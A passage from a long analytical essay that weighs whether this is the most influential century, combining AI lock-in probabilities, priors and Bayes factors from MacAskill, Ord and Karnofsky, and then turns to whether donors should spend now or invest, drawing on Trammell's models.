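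To combine the two considerations, suppose the good done by spending rises with the logarithm of the total, so that the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If people spent a hundredth as much on long-run risks in 1960 as they do now, one more dollar did a hundred times as much good then, other things being equal. If an altruist in 1960 had only a one in five chance of choosing the right problem, the advantage falls to twenty times. Opportunities today would have to be more than twenty times as good in other respects for a dollar to do more good now than in 1960.

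The result also depends on how influence is defined. In MacAskill's 2019 post, influence is the value of an *additional* unit of resources, so crowding reduces it. In Trammell's model, which MacAskill's later chapter adopts, the curve u(x) accounts for crowding, and influence is the separate scale factor s(t). On the chapter's definition, then, an empty field gives 1960 no advantage. The 2019 definition suits donors better, because they add their money to what others already spend.

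The late eighteenth century is another possible rival. MacAskill suggests that if the United States is first to develop superintelligence, and the world then builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the framers of the US Constitution will have shaped the very long run. They might have intended this, since John Adams expected American institutions to last "for thousands of years". But Adams could not have known about AI, and the chance that the Constitution would one day shape institutions in other star systems must have looked tiny. Influence is measured here by what people could expect to achieve, so a lucky result would not be enough to put that century first.

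None of these earlier centuries matters to a donor, who can only spend money now or later. If the claim is that this century is the most influential *from now on*, lock-in this century would rule out most other candidates, because people in later centuries could change little.

### Whether anyone can steer the outcome

The greater threat to both versions of the claim is that lock-in might happen this century without anyone being able to improve it. In a forum comment, MacAskill imagined a world in which people can cause short-term disturbances but never change the long-run course of history. The most influential time in such a world is when people are best at turning resources into immediate benefits. MacAskill thinks people have become much better at this. Anyone can now buy cheap life-saving medicines for the very poor, which no one could do in the 1920s. By this measure, later people would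 probably be more influential than us, so the inductive argument regains its force if nobody can affect the long run.

Steering might be hard for several reasons. Lewis expected that even within the dominant age, a few hundred people would hold the power, and a donor may have no way of reaching them. Speed could make steering harder still. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined the last hundred years of technological progress happening in ten, while people thought and decided no faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted little more than a day. People who try to influence a lock-in can also make it worse, and it is hard to predict which constitution or distribution of power will look good after a million years.

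Even preventing human extinction may change less than it seems to. MacAskill gives a better than even chance that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilization. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On these estimates, the chance that human extinction would leave the region empty is at most about 25% (0.5 × 0.5). This lowers the value of preventing extinction for someone who would be equally happy with another civilization.

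On the other side, MacAskill and Assadi list many things people could do before a lock-in. People could postpone it, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space or by requiring governments to reauthorize major treaties at intervals. They could also try to improve it by preventing any single country or company from controlling advanced AI, or by encouraging moral debate before anyone makes a permanent decision. These measures could plausibly have an effect, but listing them is not evidence that any will work.

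MacAskill attended seminars on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought they were unlikely to have much impact. He now says that he was wrong and that the ideas have been enormously influential. A contributor to the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* similarly argued that when hardly anyone has worked on a problem, people know too little to be confident that it is hopeless, and that several areas that once looked hopeless have since proved manageable. This is a good reason not to put the chance that people now can affect lock-in near zero. But it is harder to change the outcome than to influence the debate, and no one can yet tell whether work on AI risk has made the future better.

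Influence might also be highest later this century. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and a co-author compare the automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Fewer people will be working on the dangers if automation comes early, so each can achieve more, but altruists will have more money and a better understanding of what to do if it comes late. They conclude that people trying to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most influence if automation is two to ten years away, and people trying to improve the future in other ways if it is further off. They describe this as a rough note, and nothing in it implies that the most influential time falls outside this century.

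### How MacAskill's view has changed

In 2019 MacAskill gave the hinge claim a probability between 0.1% and 1%. In his 2022 book he was still cautious about AI, and considered economic stagnation the most likely course for this century, at 35%, ahead of accelerating growth. By 2025 he said artificial general intelligence was highly likely to arrive this century, most likely within two decades.

His essay on lock-in gives no new probability for the hinge claim, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier one. If we expect this century to remove a third of the variance in the future's value, we can expect at most two later centuries to remove as much, because the shares cannot total more than 100%. By that measure, this century is among the top three from now on, whereas a uniform prior over a million centuries would give it a share of one in a million.

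A century in which much is decided is not necessarily one in which a unit of resources does the most good, so MacAskill could consistently keep his old range. But he would need a very low influence probability. On the simple reading, in which AI and lock-in together have a probability of one third, a hinge probability of 1% implies:

influence probability ≤ 0.01 ÷ (1/3) = 3%

MacAskill would have to be at least 97% sure that, even if AI locked in the future this century, some other century offered more influence. With a hinge probability of 0.1%, he would have to be 99.7% sure. Crowding and the difficulty of steering are real reasons for doubt, but they hardly justify that much confidence. His recent work on what people should do before lock-in suggests that he isn't that confident.

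### Values for the two inputs

The low lock-in probability, 10%, comes from Ord's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI and doesn't include any other kind of lock-in. The middle value, 30%, is a judgement based on Karnofsky's minimum of 25% and the 37% that follows from the simplest reading of MacAskill. The high value, 80%, is an assumption for someone who largely accepts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account, in which superintelligence determines everything that follows.

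These sources contain no estimate of the influence probability, so all three values are assumptions. To make them easier to challenge, the table builds each value from three chances. Each chance assumes that AI and lock-in happen this century and that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lock-in probability** | 10% | 30% | 80% | low: Ord; middle: judgement from Karnofsky and MacAskill; high: assumption |
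| People now can steer the outcome | 30% | 70% | 95% | assumption |
| No earlier century offered more influence | 50% | 75% | 95% | assumption |
| No later century will offer more | 70% | 95% | 100% | assumption |
| **Influence probability** (product of the three rows above) | 10% | 50% | 90% | assumption |

Multiplying the two inputs gives a c of 1%, 15% or 72%. If the claim covers only this century and later ones, the row on earlier centuries does not apply, and the influence probability becomes 21%, 67% or 95%.

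## The posterior under different timelines, lock-in probabilities and priors

The probability that AI makes this the most influential century is a product of three chances:

AI-based estimate = chance of transformative AI this century × lock-in probability × influence probability

The table is an illustration, not a published estimate. It holds the influence probability at its middle value, 50%, and varies the other two inputs.

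| Lock-in probability | 10% chance of transformative AI this century | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% | 36% |

We can check the middle cell, 7.5%, by counting outcomes in 1,000 futures that look equally likely today. Transformative AI arrives this century in 500 of them, and lock-in follows this century in 30% of those, or 150. In half of the 150, or 75, people now can affect the outcome and no other century offers more influence.

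The columns cover the whole century, so anyone who starts from a forecast for 2050 has to add the chance that AI arrives later:

P(by 2100) = P(by 2050) + P(not by 2050) × P(2051–2100, if not by 2050)

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, which makes the last term two thirds: 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. Someone who has no view about the later decades can assume that the yearly chance stays constant. From the end of 2026 there are 24 years to the end of 2050 and 74 to the end of 2100, so:

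P(by 2100) = 1 − (1 − P(by 2050))^(74/24)

This converts a 20% chance by 2050 into a 50% chance by 2100, and a 53% chance by 2050 into a 90% chance by 2100. The 10% column corresponds to a chance of only 3.4% by 2050.

That column is for a determined sceptic, since the lowest of the three forecasts for the century was about 45%. Karnofsky told a commenter that economic trends alone might lead him to put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5–10%, but that figure leaves out what people have learned from AI systems themselves. The experts' 80%, a lock-in probability of 30% and an influence probability of 50% give an estimate of 12%. If the claim covers only this century and later ones, the middle influence probability is 67% and the estimate rises to 16%.

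A lock-in probability of 5% is also low, but some people who take AI seriously may have a similar estimate. One commenter on Karnofsky's series could imagine a transition to a post-human future this century with a huge amount of progress still to come in later centuries.

Readers torn between two views do better to multiply each view's probabilities before averaging the results. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to an enthusiast, who sees a 90% chance of AI this century and a 50% chance of lock-in if it comes, and a sceptic, who puts both at 10%. Averaging their inputs first gives 50% and 30%, the middle cell, and a posterior of 7.5%. Multiplying first gives a 45% chance of AI and lock-in for the enthusiast and 1% for the sceptic, which average to 23% and give a posterior of 11.5%. The second posterior is higher because, if AI does arrive, the enthusiast was probably right about it, and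 the enthusiast also thinks lock-in is more likely.

### Adding the prior

The table leaves out every future without AI lock-in this century. This century could still rank first in those futures, perhaps because of nuclear weapons or for a reason nobody has thought of. Using the prior as the chance of that gives:

posterior = AI-based estimate + (1 − chance of AI and lock-in) × prior

In the middle cell, the chance of AI and lock-in is 15%. A uniform prior over a million centuries therefore adds 0.85 × 0.000001, or less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Ord's prior of 1 in 20 adds 0.85 × 5%, or 4.25 percentage points.

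| Inputs | AI-based estimate | With a prior of 1 in a million | With 1 in 2,000 | With 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 10%, lock-in 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.30% | 5.2% |
| AI 50%, lock-in 30% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 11.75% |
| AI 90%, lock-in 80% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 37.4% |

The last column is an upper limit. Ord's 1 in 20 covers every kind of pivotal event, including lock-in through AI, so adding it to the AI-based estimate counts some lock-ins twice. Ord's 1 in 20 also has to be multiplied by the chance that people can affect the event. If that chance were one half, his prior would add about two percentage points to the middle cell instead of four.

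One commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post suggested an argument that would add more probability. Someone who gives 20% to the view that only the values they hold now matter morally should give the hinge claim nearly 20% before considering AI, because on that view the present is obviously the most influential time: nobody else will share exactly those values. MacAskill himself had said that such a view makes the low prior much less of a problem. But by this reasoning every generation is right to think its own time the most influential, so the 20% doesn't depend on anything particular to this century.

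### Why Bayes factors give such different answers

The other method is to choose a prior and multiply its odds by a fixed Bayes factor. With a factor of 100, a prior of 1 in a million gives a posterior of 0.01%, and a prior of 1 in 20 gives 84%, which is 8,400 times higher. In the middle cell above, the same change in prior raises the posterior only from 7.5% to 11.75%.

The methods disagree because the Bayes factor for the AI evidence depends on how long history is. Suppose there are a million centuries, and people see strong signs of imminent AI in only two of them, the century when AI arrives and another when the signs are false. Anyone who sees the signs then has a 50% chance of living in the century when AI arrives. Suppose also that the century when AI arrives has a 15% chance of being the most influential (a lock-in probability of 30% times an influence probability of 50%).

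If your century is the most influential one, you see the signs with a probability of about 15%. If it isn't, you live in one of the other 999,999 centuries. On average 1.85 of those have the signs: the false alarm, plus AI's own century in the 85% of cases in which it doesn't rank first. So:

Bayes factor = 0.15 ÷ (1.85 ÷ 999,999) = 81,000

With only a thousand centuries, the factor is 0.15 ÷ (1.85 ÷ 999), or 81. The posterior is 7.5% in both cases, because making the history a thousand times as long divides the prior by a thousand and multiplies the factor by a thousand.

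A fixed factor makes sense for an argument that would be equally convincing in any century. If an informal argument would persuade people a third of the time even when its conclusion was false, its factor is at most 3, whether humanity lasts ten centuries or ten million. MacAskill treats the case for lock-in roughly this way, as one weak argument for a very surprising claim. The method in this section treats the AI evidence as information about where in history we are. That seems closer to the truth for most of the evidence, because people can only watch computers approach human abilities during the short period when it happens.

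A drawing in MacAskill's chapter shows influence over time on the lock-in view as a flat line with one spike. He finds it astonishing both that there should be such a spike and that it should be "essentially now". The low prior concerns only the timing. The lock-in and influence probabilities cover whether there is a spike at all and whether it comes with AI.

The methods also give different results for a weaker claim. In 2019 MacAskill considered the claim that this is one of the ten most influential centuries, and noted that it is ten times as likely a priori but still extremely unlikely. With a fixed Bayes factor and a tiny prior, the posterior also rises about tenfold. In the middle cell it can at most double, from 7.5% to 15%, even if we assume that any century with AI lock-in is in the top ten. The remaining 85% of futures have no AI lock-in this century, and in those a uniform prior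 gives this century only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the top ten.

### Distrusting the whole AI argument

A critic can accept all of this arithmetic and still suspect that something is wrong with the whole line of reasoning. Let w be the probability that the AI argument is sound enough to use. If it isn't, we fall back on the prior:

posterior = w × AI-based estimate + (1 − w) × prior

The table shows this calculation for the middle cell. For example, with w = 10% and Ord's prior, the posterior is 0.1 × 7.5% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.25%.

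| Prior | w = 100% | w = 50% | w = 10% | w = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7.5% | 3.75% | 0.75% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 20 | 7.5% | 6.25% | 5.25% | 5.0% |

(For simplicity, the AI-based estimate here leaves out other routes to the hinge claim. Including them would raise the figure for Ord's prior at w = 10% to 5.7%.)

Under the uniform prior, a w of 10% is enough to bring the posterior inside MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1%. Under Ord's prior, distrusting the AI argument makes little difference, because someone who rejects it entirely still has a posterior of 5%.

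Is 10% a reasonable value? MacAskill gives no number, but he thinks it more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong than that we really live at the most influential time. To see how that could lead to 10%, suppose that one in a hundred arguments this ambitious is sound, that people find every sound one convincing, and that they also find a tenth of the unsound ones convincing. Then the chance that a convincing argument is sound is:

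0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 9.2%

Karnofsky thinks the key question about any claim of huge importance is whether it has better arguments, or more trustworthy people, behind it than other such claims do. In the calculation, this corresponds to the share of unsound arguments that would survive equally careful scrutiny. If only one in a hundred would, w rises to 50%. Nobody has measured either rate, so w is the least well-founded number in the calculation.

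Someone who distrusts the AI argument doesn't have to give all the remaining weight to the uniform prior. Lewis argued that a prior should lose credibility when events it rated very unlikely keep happening. If a uniform prior makes the industrial revolution or the risk of nuclear winter a one-in-a-million coincidence, for example, priors that make them more likely should gain weight at its expense. MacAskill thought that such examples prove little, but giving even a little weight to Ord's prior raises the posterior. With 10% on the AI argument, 10% on Ord's prior and 80% on the uniform one, the posterior is 0.75% + 0.5% = 1.25%, just above MacAskill's range.

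One can easily count the same doubt twice, in w and in the forecast. Many people distrust AI forecasts because earlier ones were wrong. Karnofsky thinks the excessive optimism came mainly between 1956 and 1973. After that, he says, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. He concludes that past hype does not justify a massive discount today.

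Someone who disagrees might halve the chance of AI this century from 90% to 45%, which lowers the posterior from 13.5% to 6.75% if the lock-in probability is 30%. If they also set w to 50% because of the same failed forecasts, they count the same doubt twice, and the posterior falls to 3.4%. The weight w should cover only doubts that the other inputs leave out, such as the worry that the forecasts, the lock-in estimates and the arguments about influence are all wrong together because they came from the same small group of like-minded people.

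### Which input matters most

When the prior is tiny, the posterior is practically w × the AI forecast × the lock-in probability × the influence probability. Halving any one of these halves the result, so the most uncertain input matters most. The three forecasts for this century run from about 45% to 98%, a factor of about two. The lock-in probability runs from 10% to 80%, a factor of eight, and the influence probability from 10% to 90%, a factor of nine. Reasonable people could put w anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 100%. So the date of transformative AI, which gets most of the attention, matters least of these inputs, as long as it falls within this century.

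Under Ord's prior, the chance of AI has little effect on the posterior when lock-in is unlikely. With a lock-in probability of 5%, raising the chance of AI from 10% to 90% moves the posterior only from 5.2% to 7.0%, and most of the posterior still comes from the prior. With a lock-in probability of 80%, the same change moves the posterior from 8.6% to 37.4%. A better AI forecast is therefore useful mainly to people who already think AI is likely to lead to lock-in.

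The prior takes over when trust in the AI argument falls below a certain level. The two parts of the formula contribute equally when:

w = prior ÷ (prior + AI-based estimate)

For the middle cell and Ord's prior, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.125, or 40%. For a prior of 1 in 2,000, it is 0.7%. For a uniform prior over a million centuries, or 1 in a million, it is 0.0013%, so even slight trust in the AI argument outweighs that prior.

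### Inputs that match each author's view

None of the three main authors has filled in this formula. The next table gives inputs that would lead to their stated views, which match the last column after rounding. Other combinations of inputs would work equally well.

| | AI this century | Lock-in probability | Influence probability | w | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, through distrust | 50% | 30% | 50% | 1.3% to 13% | 1 in a million | 0.1% to 1% |
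| MacAskill, through low influence | 90% | 37% | 0.3% to 3% | 100% | 1 in a million | 0.1% to 1% |
| Ord | 80% | 14% | 50% | 100% | 1 in 20 | 10% |
| Karnofsky, lower end | 67% | 45% | 50% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| Karnofsky, upper end | 67% | 90% | 50% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 30% |

Karnofsky's rows use his own forecast of two thirds, but their lock-in probabilities are well above the 25% he gives as a minimum. With a lock-in probability of exactly 25%, a result of 15% would require an influence probability of 90%, and even an influence probability of 100% would give only 17% (2/3 × 1/4), well short of his upper figure of 30%. That upper figure makes sense for his weaker claim, that this is the most important century for humanity, but using it for the hinge claim requires much more confidence in lock-in than he has expressed.

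He hasn't given an influence probability either. In *The Most Important Century*, the overview of his series, he writes that the transition could go many different ways and that "we have a chance to affect that", which is compatible with almost any probability. He also answers the objection that earlier centuries had more influence over AI. He grants that past actions will affect how the transition goes, but thinks their effects were far more chaotic and unpredictable than those of actions taken close to it. This is a reason to rank this century above 1800, but a weaker reason to rank it above the twentieth century, which includes Shulman's candidate, 1960.

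Ord's threshold is the easiest to reach. He thought the evidence could readily raise his 5% prior above 10%, and with an influence probability of 50% this requires only an 11% chance that AI and lock-in both come this century. His own estimate of the existential risk from misaligned AI this century is about 10%, which gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5% without counting any lock-in that isn't a catastrophe. If people could affect only half of the other pivotal events too, he would need 16% instead of 11%. Under a uniform prior he would need 20%.

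In a footnote to his chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's prior "a red herring", because he wants to treat living early as evidence rather than as part of the prior. As a commenter pointed out, both methods should give the same answer if the calculation is done correctly. In the formula above, the "prior" is the probability given that we live early, before considering the AI argument. If living early, on one planet and in a time of fast growth brings that probability to 0.1%, as MacAskill's replies to Lewis suggest, the AI argument can add at most 0.9 percentage points before the total exceeds the 1% top of his range. In the middle cell, w can then be no more than about 12%.

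The same footnote contains another possible reason for MacAskill's low number. Trammell's model includes the risk that extinction or lock-in comes before later people can act in a separate discount rate, not in the influence of the later time. Suppose a future century would offer twice as much influence as this one, but has only a 30% chance of arriving with anything left to decide. Its expected influence is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of ours, so this century ranks first. In Trammell's accounting, the later century has an influence of 2 and ranks first, because the 70% chance of losing the opportunity is counted in the discount rate.

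If influence is counted that way, lock-in this century no longer rules out a more influential century later, so a very low probability that this century is the most influential becomes much easier to defend. But then this century might not be the most influential even if a unit of resources does more expected good now than it would if saved for later.

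## What the estimates imply for spending now or investing

A donor doesn't need to know whether this century ranks first. They need to know whether a dollar does more expected good now than the larger sum it could become. Trammell built his model to make that comparison. In full, it adds up the good that a donor does in every year t:

total expected good = sum over all t of e^(−δt) × s(t) × u(x(t))

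Here x(t) is the donor's spending in year t, and u and s(t) are the returns curve and the influence, as before. Money that the donor keeps earns interest. The discount rate δ is the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in. It can also include the chance that the donor's own values change, which Trammell (2020), in *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, counted among the main considerations. Someone whose sum is too small to affect the returns on it should wait if:

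growth of the money × chance that it is still useful × (later influence ÷ present influence) > 1

The last factor is an expected value. MacAskill gives an example in which your best option today does one unit of good. If a future person has a 50% chance of having an option worth 2 units and a 50% chance of having one worth 0.5, their expected value is 1.25, so it is better to pass the money to them. If their chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value is 0.65, so it is better to spend the money yourself. Neither answer depends on which time is the most influential ever.

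### Why patient money gains

MacAskill's case for waiting starts from compound interest. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Part of that growth only matches the growth of the world economy. If the return is one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, the fund's *share* of the economy rises about sevenfold over the same period (1.01^200 = 7.3). The 17,000-fold figure is the relevant one for a donor who wants to buy things at a stable price, and the sevenfold figure for a donor who competes with others, for example over government policy. MacAskill adds that if civilization may last for billions of years, a delay of a few centuries loses only a tiny part of the future the donor hopes to improve.

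Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, argued that ordinary investors' impatience should make returns outpace the cost of doing good. He later explained the mechanism to Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to*. Suppose it will cost 4% more next year to make somebody equally better off. If people also care 2% less about next year's welfare than about this year's, they will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.06 next year. A donor who cares equally about both years still earns the extra 2%. Over 200 years, that extra 2% a year multiplies the good a fund can do about 52 times.

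Land prices reflect the same impatience among buyers. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys land and sells a hundred-year lease on it pays about 10% of the purchase price to own all use of the land after the lease ends.

Trammell also calculated how far growth could make up for a badly chosen recipient. At a return of 4.4% a year, a fund grows to about 165,000 times its original size in 279 years. He estimates that giving the fund to typical investors in rich countries at that point, when they would be 250 times richer than now, would add more to human welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. This assumes that a given gain in welfare counts the same whoever receives it and that extra money still helps the very rich a little. He uses the example to limit how much the end of global poverty could weaken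 the case for waiting, not to recommend such a gift.

Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. The case is often stronger when there are also less patient donors, because they will pay for today's work anyway. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that patient funders may then spend nothing for long periods. He has suggested a period of about fifty years for a patient donor who shares a narrow cause with an equally rich donor of ordinary impatience, and perhaps a thousand years for one who wants to raise human consumption in general. He thought even Covid-19 was probably not a reason for patient donors to spend more, since governments and impatient donors were willing to pay and most of the damage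 would be over within a few years.

He also argues from priors that the present is unlikely to be the best time to give. Similarly, a person in need whom you happen to pass in the street is unlikely to be the one who can make the best use of your money, so you should look for someone elsewhere. But nobody can send money to the 23rd century as reliably as a bank can send it across the world.

### Value drift and seizure

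A fund can stop serving its founder's goals because a government seizes it or because of value drift, in which its later managers want something else. A commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post cited two groups of people whose commitment fell by 11% and 18% a year over five years. The commenter also guessed that charities with clear founding values keep them for about a decade after their founders leave. Another commenter mentioned the Ford Foundation, whose goals now differ greatly from Henry Ford's.

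MacAskill replied that a small donor can earn at least 2% a year and shouldn't expect the yearly chance of losing the money, including through value drift, to be that high. Founders can plan their succession, write their aims into a charter and divide the money among countries and like-minded people. He thinks this is easier for someone whose values are impartial and can be written on one page than for someone with idiosyncratic values. He also pointed out that values may appear to drift because later managers understand better than the founder what is worth doing.

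His conclusion follows from the rates he assumes. At a 5% return and a 2% yearly chance of loss, a fund has only a 1.8% chance of lasting 200 years, but its expected size is still about 300 times the original. Nearly all the expected benefit comes from the few funds that survive. The expected value stops growing if the yearly chance of loss reaches 4.8%. At 10%, roughly what a lifespan of a decade implies, it would shrink by 5.5% a year. The commenter thought that reducing drift to about a tenth of its historical rate was unlikely, though not implausible. The case for investing over centuries therefore depends on building an unusually faithful institution, much more than the case for investing over one or two decades, when donors can look after the money themselves.

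### What AI forecasts change

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. A donor can spend now or wait 24 years, until the end of 2050. At 5% a year, the money grows to 3.2 times its original value. If lock-in comes first, the money is useless. The table multiplies the growth by the chance that lock-in has not come by then, assuming that any lock-in follows soon after AI arrives.

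| Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | Chance that it then brings lock-in by 2050 | Chance of lock-in first | Expected growth | Waiting wins if later influence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.2 times | 32% of today's |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 2.8 times | 35% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 2.7 times | 36% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.9 times | 111% |

If influence stays level, waiting is better than spending now in every row except the last. The chance of lock-in has to exceed 69% to outweigh 24 years of investment growth. So a donor who takes AI seriously enough to give lock-in by 2050 a probability of 15% can still have a reason to wait.

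That reason is weaker than it looks, because influence will probably not stay level. If the world economy grows by 4% a year, it will be 2.6 times as large in 2050. If each unit of resources has proportionally less effect then, its influence will be 39% of today's, barely above the 36% threshold. Adding a 2% yearly chance of value drift or seizure raises the threshold to 59%, which would make spending now the better choice.

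Other omissions favour waiting. Later donors will know more, which for Trammell was the dominant consideration in 2018. They may also see lock-in coming. Suppose that in the last row the donor gets enough warning in half of the cases with lock-in, and spends the money after it has doubled. The expected growth is then:

0.28 × 3.2 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.6 times

A high probability of lock-in is a strong argument against tying up money until 2050, but a much weaker one against holding money that can be spent earlier if events warrant it.

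The assumed return may also be far too low. If machines take over most work, owners of capital could become very rich. A tenfold return would outweigh even a 72% chance of lock-in, provided other donors did not become equally rich.

### Waiting for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill now argues for waiting over this shorter timescale. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, instead of before it. They think investors who expect this period could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. Organizations now grow slowly because good staff are hard to find, but donors could then pay for AI systems to research biological defence, information security or population ethics.

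This proposal differs from a fund that lasts for centuries. On this view, the coming decades may be decisive, but a donor should still wait for the decisive part. The hinge claim only compares centuries with each other, so even someone certain of it may have a reason to keep their money until 2032.

MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charity-funding platform Manifund, proposes 30–50%. It argues mainly that other donors who expect transformative AI already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast. Somebody who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding for their cause. If they wait until it becomes $10 billion, it may be only 1% of a trillion dollars a year in funding.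 If impact is proportional to share of funding, waiting would reduce this donor's impact by a factor of 50.

The reply also argues that new organizations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that people should spend while they still have power over events. MacAskill partly agrees. He says his argument might fail if learning to give well requires a long sequence of real-world trials that machine thinking cannot shorten. He also agrees that the best use of money may be to spend it now on making later giving faster and more effective.

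The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. He thinks that by the time the money has grown, people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding, so "the points of highest leverage will be gone" (quoted in August 2026 by a commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*). Another commenter traced the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. On that view, improving the future matters more than preventing extinction, and some of the best opportunities may come late.

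The share argument is the strongest of these objections, because it holds even if MacAskill is right about returns. It depends on how much of the new wealth its owners will give away and to which causes. A donor whose cause few others will support can expect less crowding, and so has more reason to wait.

Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors than for large ones. But Trammell's 2020 paper found that the relative gain from investing increases as the patient donor's share of the funding shrinks. The two probably differ because they consider different situations. In Trammell's model, small donors gain by letting impatient funders pay for current work. Today's small donors may instead find projects that large donors have missed, and they don't have to work out how to spend billions well.

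Trammell's recent work is on the economics of AI. Epoch AI's page on him, *Phil Trammell*, summarizes a July 2026 report on whether the difficulty of dividing and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could delay an intelligence explosion. A slower transition would give donors more time to act during it and less reason to rush beforehand.

### How much to spend when returns diminish

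The calculations so far treat the choice as all or nothing. When returns diminish, it makes sense to spend some money in every period. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a spending rule that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, in a form it credits to Trammell. If influence is constant, r is the interest rate and η measures how fast returns diminish, the share to spend each year is:

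(rη − r + δ) ÷ η

With logarithmic returns, η is 1 and the share equals δ. The interest rate drops out because the fund's extra growth exactly offsets the lower value of each additional dollar. For example, a 15% chance of lock-in over 24 years corresponds to a δ of 0.7% a year, and a 72% chance to 5.3%. Adding a 2% annual chance of drift or seizure raises these to 2.7% and 7.3%. In 2019, Shulman guessed that the people and funders in effective altruism were giving away perhaps 1–2% of their total resources a year or less, counting their future earnings and the resources of future supporters.

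If returns to spending are logarithmic, donors should spend in proportion to each period's influence. In Shulman's example, a period with ten times the influence of another should get ten times the money, not all of it. He argued that finding a more influential time ahead does not by itself justify spending nothing today. MacAskill agreed that donors should divide their money between the present and the future. He expected many projects to have increasing returns at first because of fixed costs, which would favour larger and less frequent spending.

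The same rule shows what a modest posterior can justify. Suppose, again for illustration, that a donor can send money to any of ten centuries, this one included. Each has an influence of 1, except that this century has an influence of 100 if it is the hinge. (If it isn't, assume that the hinge lies outside the donor's reach.) With the 7.5% posterior from the middle case, this century's expected influence is:

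0.075 × 100 + 0.925 × 1 = 8.4

The donor should spend 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 9), or 48%, of today's resources this century. A posterior of 1% gives 18%, and 0.1% gives 11%, only slightly more than the 10% from an equal split. The result depends as much on the assumed factor of 100 as on the probability, and the published estimates of the hinge claim don't include such a factor. A donor who thought the hinge was only twice as influential as other times would spend 11% even with a posterior of 7.5%.

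### Acting on a probable false alarm

Lewis gave a more dramatic example, in which evidence raises the probability that the hinge falls in this decade from one in a million to 1%. This would still probably be a false alarm. But if nobody expects to see a probability that high again for a thousand years, perhaps people should "drop everything to work on it". He added that how often they should do this depends on how common such alarms are and how reliably people can look after resources over long periods.

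MacAskill accepted the reasoning but found it hard to imagine a situation in which someone should give this decade 1% and be confident that each of the next 99 decades should get much less. If all hundred decades get 1%, the hinge is certain to fall within those thousand years, and this decade is no more likely than any other. His doubt is reasonable for evidence such as fast growth, which would apply equally to the next few centuries. It is less convincing for AI, because after a lock-in the probability for later decades would fall sharply.

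Lewis's advice also has to be weighed against compound interest. A probability of 1% is 10,000 times one in a million, but money invested at 5% a year grows by that factor in 189 years. If there is a 2% chance each year of losing the fund, its expected value takes about 320 years to grow as much. Someone who trusted a fund to last that long could still prefer to wait, but someone who doubted it would last even a century should take the 1% probability very seriously.

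### Whether the prior also counts against investing

Shlegeris objected that donors cannot use a uniform prior to support long-term investing. If money grows exponentially over long periods, the earliest investors can do the most good, so people alive now would have far better opportunities than nearly everyone who will ever live. The prior makes such a special position very improbable, so it should count against the power of investing just as it counts against the claim that this century is the most influential.

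MacAskill agreed that the present is almost certainly not the best time in history to invest, but replied that investing now only has to be better than spending now. If a small donor has 70 years in which to give, and the best opportunities vary greatly in value from year to year, only one year is the best and the donor should save in the other 69. To justify saving, the donor only has to believe that this year probably isn't the best, whereas spending requires believing that it is.

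This only partly answers the charge of inconsistency. Comparing two options today doesn't require either of them to be the best ever. But a fund that grows 17,000-fold would still give its founders extraordinary power over the future, and the only reason to believe they have it is that they live early. MacAskill can fairly appeal to that reason, since everyone can observe that they live early, but so can defenders of the hinge claim.

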